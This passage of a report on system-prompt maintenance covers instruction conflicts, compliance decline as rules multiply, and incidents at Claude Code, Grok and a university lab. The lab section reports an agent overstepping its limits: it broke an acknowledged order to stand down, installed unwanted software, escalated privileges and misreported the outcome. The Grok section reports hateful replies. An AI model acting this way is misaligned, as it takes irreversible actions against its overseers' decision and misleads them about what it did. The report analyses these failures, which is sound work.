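The researchers ran 14 open-weight models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ran each Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning on and off, which gave 26 combinations of model and mode and 1,887,356 scored replies. They used ordinary code to determine which instruction each reply followed. The percentages below are shares of "decided" replies, which clearly followed one of the conflicting instructions. Each range covers all the models and modes in a family.

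| Arrangement | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines in the system message: followed the first | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| Two lines in one user message: followed the first | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| The same two lines in separate user messages: followed the first | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line in the system message against a line in a later message: followed the operator's | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

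For gpt-oss, "system message" here means its developer message.

The first two rows are the most relevant to patches. When both lines were in one user message, every model favoured the first, following it in 72% to 95% of decided replies. When both were in the system message, models followed the second line in 11% to 36%. Splitting the same two lines between separate user messages reduced the first line's share by 20 to 61 percentage points, so an order effect measured within one message is weak evidence of what happens across several.

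The last row shows which instruction ranked higher for each model family. Qwen models usually followed an instruction in a later message over a conflicting one in the system message. The gpt-oss models usually followed the system message, which fits OpenAI's training them to rank developer instructions above users' instructions. That result is weaker if replies in which the model took no action are included: the larger model then followed the developer's instruction in 51% of replies and the smaller one in 35%.

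Putting a policy in the system message didn't always make models follow it more often. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 combinations followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message with the same label, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The role itself may not be the cause, because the models' chat formats put tool definitions in the system or developer turn. A policy in the system message therefore sat beside those definitions, while a policy in the user message came after them. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

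Models were also inconsistent. Laddha and colleagues tried to predict which of three or five conflicting instructions a model would follow, based on its usual choice in the same arrangement. Even then, they were right for only 44% to 70% of replies, so a team that tests a conflict once will learn very little.

The study tested no closed frontier model, and most of its instructions were a single line. For 50 scenarios, it placed the instructions inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. With this added text, the gpt-oss models followed the operator's line 15 to 30 points less often, while the Qwen models followed it more often in some cases and less often in others. A vendor's prompt of several thousand words could produce still different results.

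### Why an appended correction may fail

These results suggest that a model may follow an old rule instead of a correction appended below it, though nobody has tested this on a vendor's product prompt. Suppose Harrow's prompt has long included an instruction to sign off with "Kind regards", and the marketing team adds a line at the bottom to use "The Harrow team" instead. If Harrow used one of the models in WhoWins, the old sign-off would probably survive in most replies, and marketing might then add a third line in capitals.

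*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a small real example in which an automatic optimiser was maintaining an agent's prompt. One section of the prompt opened with an emphatic order to read a reference file, and four test cases timed out because the agent kept trying to use file tools it didn't have. The optimiser added a plainly worded exception to the end of the section, which fixed two of the cases. It then moved the exception to the top and rewrote it as a "superseding priority override", and all four passed.

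The second attempt changed both position and wording, so the case doesn't show which one mattered. Four cases is also a very small sample. The paper's explanation is that the agent acted on the first instruction and never reached the exception. That can't be literally right, because a language model receives the whole prompt before it produces any output. More likely, the exception had too little influence on the output.

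By contrast, models tested on *ConInstruct* (He et al.), a benchmark of user requests with conflicting constraints, were more likely to satisfy whichever constraint came later. The test of order covered three kinds of conflict, with 100 requests for each. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with human labels in 90% of the cases checked.

The position of the task may explain part of the disagreement. A typical request in *ConInstruct* gives the task first ("Send an email to a software developer") and then the constraints. In the single-message tests in WhoWins, both conflicting lines came before the task. Laddha and colleagues found a related effect in tests of Qwen 3 with separate messages. The later line's share was 17 to 29 points lower when both lines came before the task. They suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction.

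A system prompt comes before the user's request, so its patches are arranged more like the lines in *WhoWins*. But the two studies also tested different models, and *ConInstruct* included closed ones. It is safest for a team not to assume that the model will follow its newest line, and to test both orders on the model it uses.

Sending the correction as a separate message, as Codex does with permissions, may help but isn't certain to. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in separate user messages, the later one prevailed in 16 of the 26 combinations. The gpt-oss models followed the earlier one slightly more often than not, even though the Model Spec's tie-break favours the later message. OpenAI released those models before the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, and its current commercial models may behave differently.

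### Stating the priority in the prompt

A developer can also state which instruction should prevail. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on conflicts between an agent's saved memory and a skill's documentation, by adding a directive at the top of the prompt saying that the documentation "MUST take absolute and total precedence". If the directive had worked perfectly, the models would have followed the documentation every time.

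GPT-OSS followed the directive in 100% of conflicts about facts and procedures, 97% of those about formatting and 90% of those about permissions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model still went against the directive in 13% of factual conflicts and 17% of formatting conflicts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the directive raised compliance from 39% to 65% for formatting and from 77% to 92% for permissions, but lowered it from 52% to 41% for facts and from 48% to 36% for procedures.

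WhoWins included a similar test with numbered priorities. Each of two conflicting instructions had a number from 1 to 6, and under a rule in the system message, lower numbers took precedence. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped models follow the rule. For the largest Qwen 3.5 model, it raised the share of decided replies that did so from 76% to 95%.

Those shares leave out replies that followed neither instruction. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies, but in only 87.1% of all usable ones. Counting all usable replies, no model kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time. Stating a priority is therefore worthwhile, but for a rule like Harrow's refund limit it doesn't replace a check in the payment software.

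### Models rarely mention the conflict

A conflict would be easier to find if the model reported it. In *WhoWins*, at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged, for every model and mode tested. *WhoWins* searched the answers for fixed keywords and didn't examine the models' reasoning, so it may have missed some unusual phrasing. The rates in *ConInstruct* were higher for some models, but most replies there didn't mention the conflict either.

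He and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask the user to clarify. They tested it on requests with one conflict and with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
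| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The prompt worked on real conflicts, but the models also asked many needless questions. At these rates, if 10 requests in 1,000 contained a conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would ask for clarification on about eight of them and on about 277 of the 990 consistent requests. Newer models may do better, but He and colleagues didn't test the prompt on any.

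In a deployed product, the question would also often go to someone who can't answer it. A customer of Harrow Lamps can say which lamp arrived cracked, but can't see the two lines about apologies or decide which one the company meant to keep.

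## How extra instructions weaken compliance with the rest

Even if Harrow Lamps settled its argument about apologies and removed every other contradiction from its prompt, the assistant would still break some of the rules. A model that nearly always follows any one instruction can often miss at least one in a long list.

### The arithmetic of many rules

If a model follows each of n rules independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. For 50 rules at 99% each, that is about 61%.

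| Chance of following each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 50 rules | All of 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

In this calculation, each rule adds another chance to fail but doesn't weaken the others. The n in the formula is the number of rules that apply to a given reply, which is usually smaller than the number of lines in the prompt. For example, Harrow's refund limit doesn't count towards n in a conversation about light bulbs.

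Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested in the laboratory whether multiplying the rates at which models follow individual instructions predicts how often they follow all of them. They used compatible instructions for writing tasks. For ten instructions, the prediction was wrong by 34 percentage points on average when they measured each instruction's rate alone, but by only two points when they measured it with the other nine present. Multiplying therefore works quite well if the rates are measured with the full list present, because the rate for each instruction changes as the list gets longer.

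In one coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. With five more style rules, Gemini's rate fell to 20% and Claude's to 2%. One of the added rules required a licence notice, which tends to contain long sentences, so the combination of that rule and the line-length limit may matter more than the number of rules.

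Independence is also only an approximation because several rules can depend on the same feature of an answer. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A wrong sentence count broke every constraint that relied on it. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was weak, at 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Shared failures make an answer that meets every constraint slightly more likely than the formula predicts, because they concentrate the mistakes in fewer answers.

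Averages across models can also mislead. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. A model that met each constraint independently 41% of the time would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸). Much of the gap probably comes from averaging strong and weak models, since the strong ones produce nearly all of the answers that meet all eight.

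### Twenty guardrails and 500 keywords

In February 2025, Mu, Lu and colleagues added between one and 20 guardrail rules to the system prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game. Each rule required particular text under a particular condition, and the researchers sent messages that met those conditions. The five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose. The test involved no conflicting instructions, attacks, tools or long conversations. Prompts that people had written for custom assistants contained 5.1 guardrails on average, so 20 was high but plausible.

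*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At the maximum, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) later rescored the outputs and found that every configuration included at least 92% of the words when there were ten, but only 7% to 69% when there were 500.

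Both are laboratory results about models that companies have since replaced, and the IFScale figures no longer describe leading models. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, reran the test in spring 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 required words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began missing words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, when it didn't refuse the task. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

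Arize concludes that developers can now write very long, detailed instructions with some confidence, but concedes that keywords are only a proxy for other rules. Keywords are easier to follow than some other rules, because a model has to use a required word only once, whereas it has to observe a ban on a letter in every word it writes. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits about 50, which is harmless in a business report but might not be if one of them were a safety rule.

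### Mixed rules on 2026 models

Tests with more varied rules give much lower limits for models of the same generation. In Vasileva's test, models satisfied a constraint 72% of the time on average when it appeared alone, and each additional constraint multiplied that rate by about 0.92. GPT-5.5, the best model, satisfied the whole list less than half the time once it had seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. The constraints were unusually hard, as the 72% suggests.

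Compliance also depended on the kind of constraint. With each added constraint, rules about structure lost twice as much of their original success rate as rules about words. Compliance fell fastest for rules the model had to track throughout the answer and hardly fell at all for simple yes-or-no choices. The order of the constraints made almost no difference. Asking the model to plan first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or make five attempts raised the number of constraints it could handle by only one or two.

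*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on lists of 10 to 160 rules about word counts, required and forbidden words, openings, endings and paragraphs. At 80 rules, none of the models produced a perfect response in 160 attempts, whatever the formatting. Even a model that followed each rule 94% of the time would be expected to produce only about one, so the result is consistent with high compliance on individual rules. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

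This evidence does not point to a fixed limit on how many instructions a model can handle. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested up to 128 rules and found that performance declined from the first few rules onwards, by a roughly constant amount (in log-odds) each time the number doubled. Based on its estimates, a model that follows a rule 95% of the time when given that rule alone would follow it about 94% of the time alongside one other rule, and about 56% of the time in a list of 65 to 128. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found that the size of this effect varied between models, and that for one of them the number of rules hardly mattered within the range tested.

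### Commands, plain statements and filler

When a model overlooks a rule, its developer may well repeat it in capitals. McCauley and colleagues found that stronger wording can help a model follow that rule, but this doesn't show what happens to the neighbouring rules. The vendor prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected average about a dozen emphatic lines each, and a marker such as IMPORTANT can't make one line stand out if a dozen others have it too.

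*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) offers some evidence of how one instruction affects compliance with the others in a prompt. The laboratory tests used the same version of Claude Code's prompt that Mason had checked for contradictions. Mason translated the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, removed blocks one at a time, and used 22 test messages in English to measure how well models followed the rest.

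With the English prompt, removing any of the 22 blocks that could safely be removed lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's overall score. Removing the block that banned time estimates lowered it by 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale. Each test message counts for only 1/22 of the average, or about 0.045, so the model must have done worse on other instructions too. With the Spanish prompt, removing the same block raised the score by 0.078, and most other removals also raised it. The instructions seemed to interfere with one another in Spanish but support one another in English, contrary to what this section's other evidence would suggest.

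Mason argues that a command carries a different social force in different languages, whereas a plain statement carries over better. To test this, Mason took a block that forbade certain tools during commits and rewrote it as a list of items marked "Disabled" or "Required". The variance between languages in how well models followed that block fell by 81%. Rewriting three Spanish commands as statements also changed the average effect of removing blocks in pairs from +0.010 to −0.055, meaning the instructions now mostly supported one another.

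The explanation is plausible but the evidence for it is thin:

- The original Spanish average of +0.010 is close to zero, so "interference" may be too strong a word for it.
- The reversal between English and Spanish comes from one small model, with three trials per message.
- The rewritten commit block had a clearer layout as well as a different grammatical mood, and either could have helped.
- Its p-value of 0.045 is the lowest the test could give, because it ranked one rewritten block against 21 controls and 1/22 is 0.045.
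- Gemini Flash 2.0 failed the commit test in every language after the rewrite.

Mason also padded the Mandarin prompt with neutral, irrelevant text until it was as long as the English one. Haiku's score on delegating complex searches to another agent fell from 1.0 to 0.28, but Gemini's score on communicating in ordinary text rose from 0 to 1. Irrelevant text can evidently change what a model does, though not always for the worse.

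### An experiment with 1,650 coding sessions

The strongest evidence against the idea that longer files weaken compliance with their rules comes from an experiment on developers' instruction files, reported in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites the experiment as finding no statistically significant effect of file length, order or conflict across 1,650 sessions, though the results are slightly less uniform than that summary.

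McMillan had Claude Code work on two software projects with a CLAUDE.md file whose one target rule required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked each function, which gave 16,050 observations. Without the rule, no agent wrote the comment. The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five coding tasks, with 50 sessions per condition.

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
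|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom of a 250-line file | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file; with AGENTS.md added; with two nested files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A study can get a non-significant result because it failed to detect a real effect, so McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about ten times as probable if length had no effect as if it had one, and about 19 times as probable if conflict had none. This is good evidence that neither had much effect on compliance with this rule within the range tested.

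There is no such support for position or the number of files. McMillan writes that the margin of error, ±5.9 percentage points, rules out effects larger than about six points. But the observed difference between the top and bottom of the file was also 5.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of nearly 12 points. The same uncertainty applies to the three-file arrangement, which was six points below the single file.

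The task and how far the session had progressed both affected compliance more than the layout of the file did. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page but only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, the odds at the fifteenth function would be less than half those at the first. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not predicted it. It also varied a lot by task, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline.

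### Whether AGENTS.md files help

Developers ultimately care whether the agent completes the task, not just whether it obeys the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 138 real programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each model worked without a file, with a model-generated one, and with the developers' own. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

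| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points compared with having no file, and the generated files lowered it by about two, but neither difference was significant. Generated files raised costs by 23% on these tasks and by 20% on another 300 tasks from a standard benchmark. McMillan cites the study as showing that instruction files tend to reduce success, but the study's revised text doesn't support that claim for files in general.

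The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Removing the section on testing from generated files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the 138 tasks, with no significant change in success. Following an instruction can therefore add cost without improving results.

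Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner, probably because the project's own documentation already covered it. When the researchers deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

Other studies of instruction files also disagree. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that Lulla and colleagues found shorter running times and lower token use with an AGENTS.md file. Zhang and colleagues found that the only individual rules that improved performance were explicit prohibitions, and that randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules selected by people.

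### Why the results differ

McMillan counted lines in a file, while Vasileva counted constraints on an answer, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. File length is a poor measure of how many demands a model faces at once. If each line in McMillan's files had reduced compliance as much as one of Vasileva's constraints, compliance with the `// @tracked` rule would have fallen almost to zero within 100 lines, since 0.922¹⁰⁰ is about 0.0003. Compliance was actually about the same at 25 lines and 500. Most of the added lines were ordinary project conventions that probably had little to do with the function the agent was writing, whereas all of Vasileva's constraints applied to the same short answer.

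The type of instruction matters too. The comment that McMillan tested is a fixed string in a fixed place, so it resembles an IFScale keyword more than a rule about structure. Compliance with harder rules may fall more. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes an experiment in which adding structural constraints to programming tasks, such as required layers, lowered agents' test pass rate by an average of 27 percentage points.

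McMillan's finding on conflict also seems to clash with the laboratory tests in which the order of two conflicting lines strongly affected which one a model followed. But in McMillan's study, the target rule was specific, used the word "MUST" and gave a reason, while the opposing rule was general advice about keeping functions readable. A model may have treated the target rule as an exception to that advice.

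A limit measured on one model is a poor guide to another, because differences between models are often larger than the effects under study. Under identical conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote McMillan's comment 12.8 points less often than Sonnet 4.6, a bigger difference than any from rearranging the file. In Vasileva's test, each added constraint reduced Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by about 2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by about 28%.

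Statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, explains some of the remaining disagreement. McMillan's design had a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of file length, but a much smaller chance of detecting a one-point effect. Yet a one-point drop in compliance, from 99% to 98%, on each of 50 rules would reduce the chance that a model follows all of them from 61% to 36%.

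## Product failures traced to system-prompt changes

A prompt change can pass a company's tests and still make the product worse. On April 16, 2026, after several weeks of testing, Anthropic added one line to Claude Code's system prompt. It removed the line four days later, when a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Companies rarely say publicly which wording caused a fault, but xAI has done so for its Grok chatbot. Two researchers have also published the logs of a university agent that ignored an order.

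### A length limit in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this helps the model with hard problems but uses more output tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce the length through training, changes to how the product displays the model's thinking, and the system prompt. It added a line to the prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

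Anthropic wrote the line to correct a habit of Opus 4.7 and shipped it with that model. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also received the line, so it affected their users too.

While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt, using a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic hasn't named the evaluation, given the number of runs, or explained whether 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the score. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, and reliably detecting one this small takes a large sample. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the result was the same on both models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) overstates the result by calling it a 3% drop in quality, since it comes from only one evaluation.

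Anthropic also wrote that the line made the coding worse "in combination with other prompt changes", which it didn't identify, so the line might have been harmless in a different prompt. The company also didn't explain how a limit on length had this effect. Perhaps the model works out part of a problem in the text it writes between tool calls, and 25 words are too few for that.

### Two faults outside the prompt

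The complaints had started long before April 16. Anthropic traced them to three changes, only one of which involved the prompt's wording.

| Change | In effect | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
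| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

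By Anthropic's dates, the length limit didn't overlap with either the lower effort setting or the bug. Those two faults overlapped for 12 days, and the limit shipped six days after the bug was gone, so it can't explain most of the complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported heavy users' anger on April 14, two days before the limit shipped.

Users, though, would have had trouble telling the faults apart. A programmer who had a bad week in late March might have been using the lower setting, a damaged session or both. When Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7, someone with a damaged session might well have concluded that nothing had improved. If that person had another bad week starting on April 16, it would have looked like the same decline.

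Anthropic had similar trouble. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and at first the company had difficulty distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. Some employees used test builds instead of the public version, and an unrelated change to the display of the model's thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

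InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent was doing less research before it edited code and reasoning less. Either the effort setting or the bug could produce that pattern, so outside measurements could confirm a decline without identifying its cause.

### After the revert

A Reddit user claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed them, and InfoQ treated this as confirmed. But the phrases the user quoted, "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", don't come from the line with the word limits. It is more likely that Claude Code's prompt contained several separate instructions to be brief and that Anthropic removed one of them. The user also wrote a script to counteract the remaining instructions and reported better output. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis,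 but one person's results with a script aimed at different wording are weak evidence.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, to continue the ablations, and to release riskier changes gradually. It also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md instruction file that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model.

### Instructions that xAI had retired

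The Grok account on X replies to people who tag it in their posts. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the account. The update unintentionally added deprecated instructions to those Grok received. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the account's replies about 16 hours after the update.

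Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported the company's explanation later that week. xAI had run ablations on the revived text and identified three lines as responsible, which Willison (2025) also quoted:

- a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- a line about understanding the tone, context and language of a post and reflecting them in the reply;
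- a line that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

Only the line about giving offence looks risky on its face. Telling Grok to match the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about gardening, but in a hateful thread it amounts to telling it to write hatefully. According to xAI, the three lines led Grok to set aside its core values to give engaging replies, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. This explanation fits most of what happened, but it fits less well with Engadget's report that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users.

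The revived text was probably only about two months out of date. In May 2025, a news agency report in Newsday (2025) quoted Grok's published prompt, which included the sentence "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The deprecated block contained the same sentence. By July 8, Fortune (2025) reported, xAI had newer wording that told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. The older prompt was evidently still in the code, and like the dead code paths that Sculley and colleagues warned about, it did nothing until an unrelated change activated it.

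### Doubts about xAI's explanation

xAI had made other changes to Grok that week. Musk announced on July 4 that it had improved "significantly", and over the holiday weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted that line after the outburst, and many people assumed it was the cause.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a line in a system prompt. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz was confident that adding the same line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he took extra training as the default explanation. Both wrote before xAI blamed the deprecated instructions, so they were judging the wrong line, but their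 point about training also applies to the revived instructions.

Mowshowitz also noted that Grok had reportedly behaved normally in its private chat tab. If both versions used the same model, this supports xAI's explanation, because the difference would have to come from the instructions or from the posts Grok was reading. But the models may have been different. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* mentions a theory that the public account was already running Grok 4 before xAI announced it. Read thought it likely that a badly worded prompt and new training data had both contributed.

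xAI's explanation didn't satisfy everyone. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called it "a flimsy excuse" and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. It also pointed out that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. Musk himself partly contradicted the company, which had absolved the underlying model. On July 12, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

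The explanations are compatible. If the hateful replies stop when an engineer removes a line from the system prompt, the line was a trigger, but a differently trained model might not have produced those replies with the line in place. xAI published no results from its ablations, so nobody outside the company can check even whether the line was a trigger.

Tests by the New York Times suggest that a few lines in the system prompt could change Grok's politics on some subjects. The Decoder reports that by July 11, xAI's deliberate updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

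xAI deleted the revived block and restructured the code around it. Within days it was adding to the prompt again. One new line, which Willison connected to a "Hitler surname problem" in Grok 4, told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### The edit of May 2025

Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. According to Newsday, someone at xAI had changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. In February, the company had also blamed an employee for an instruction that protected Musk and Donald Trump from criticism.

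The South Africa instruction was new, and Grok applied it far too widely, but the main failure was poor access control. One person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, and a tidier prompt would not have prevented that.

xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's prompts. Neither measure helped much in July. The old instructions returned through a code update, which a check on prompt edits could easily miss, and people who read the published prompt blamed a different line.

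### "Be resourceful" and "stand down"

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a failure by an agent that handled daily operations for an epidemiology laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The instructions were the lab's own, so the case concerns a developer's instruction file rather than a vendor's product prompt. No prompt edit triggered the failure, as the relevant lines had been in the file all along.

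The agent had one guideline to ask before doing "anything you're uncertain about" and another that read, "Be resourceful before asking. Try to figure it out." The guidelines had no stated order of priority, and neither mentioned installing software. Cuadros and Maiga call the two guidelines genuinely conflicting, but they also left a gap, because neither required the agent to ask about an installation it was confident about.

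The incident began when the head of the lab shared information about a new software tool. The agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the head of the lab decided to wait. The reviewing agent then told the first agent to "stand down", and it acknowledged the message. No software enforced the decision to wait, and the first agent could run any command its account allowed.

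Six hours later the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the answer to the lab's technical problems. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent treated this as approval and began installing the tool in the same turn.

Over the next few minutes, the agent added 107 unwanted components, overwrote the list of its 17 existing skills, installed a program system-wide, and tried to use administrator rights it didn't have. Whenever a step failed, it tried a more powerful one. The head of the lab noticed twelve minutes after forwarding the thread and told the agent to stop, which it did.

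The cleanup took much longer. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide program about 18 hours later but missed everything else. Only a full examination three days after the incident revealed the 107 components and the overwritten list.

Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the general instruction to be resourceful outweighed the specific instruction to stand down because the forwarded thread made the general one seem more relevant. They note that one case can't establish this. The case does show that a deployed agent can acknowledge a prohibition and break it within hours without any attacker, but not how often that happens, whether another model would do the same, or whether the thread made any difference to an agent already inclined to get the tool installed. A controlled test would vary only the forwarded material.

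The agent's own explanations don't settle the question. It first reported that the installation had failed because a component was missing, but in a later interview it gave a fluent account of having wrongly overridden an order. The same model produced both. It volunteered the first explanation, while the interviewer's questions probably shaped the second. Cuadros and Maiga therefore rely mainly on system logs. This is especially important because one of the two had built the system and took part in the incident.

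The paper recommends that software enforce prohibitions of this kind, but the fix it records is a new section in the agent's instruction file, with "MANDATORY" and "ZERO TOLERANCE" in the heading. The written order had not stopped any of the agent's commands during the incident. The last command failed because a permission was missing.

### Old debts and ordinary mistakes

Under a strict definition, a failure that involves a prompt counts as prompt debt only if earlier maintenance of the instructions would have prevented it.

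| Incident | Part that looks like debt | Part that was an ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, April 2026 | An untested interaction with other prompt changes | Narrow tests, and a fix for one model that reached three |
| Grok, July 2025 | Retired instructions left in the code | An update that reached the public with the old text attached |
| Grok, May 2025 | None that xAI disclosed | An edit that bypassed review |
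| Cincinnati agent | Guidelines with no ranking, and a decision recorded only in a message | Broad access to the computer with no rule on installation |

Grok's July failure is the clearest example here of a failure caused by configuration debt. If xAI had deleted the old prompt text when it wrote the replacement, the update could not have restored it.

In the Claude Code case, the harmful line had been in the public product for only four days, and better testing would have caught it. Configuration debt could have contributed only through the other changes that Anthropic mentioned. If the prompt already contained several instructions about brevity, as the Reddit user's quotations suggest, together they had a harmful effect that nobody had measured. But Anthropic described those other additions as changes too, so they may have been just as recent. On the public evidence, this was mainly a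 release error.

The Cincinnati agent is harder to classify. Its guidelines were unranked, and a ranking might have helped. But the lab had been running the agent with the same access for only about two weeks, which left little time for configuration debt to accumulate. Cuadros and Maiga accept that unsafe engineering partly explains what happened, and it may explain most of it.

### Which failures become public

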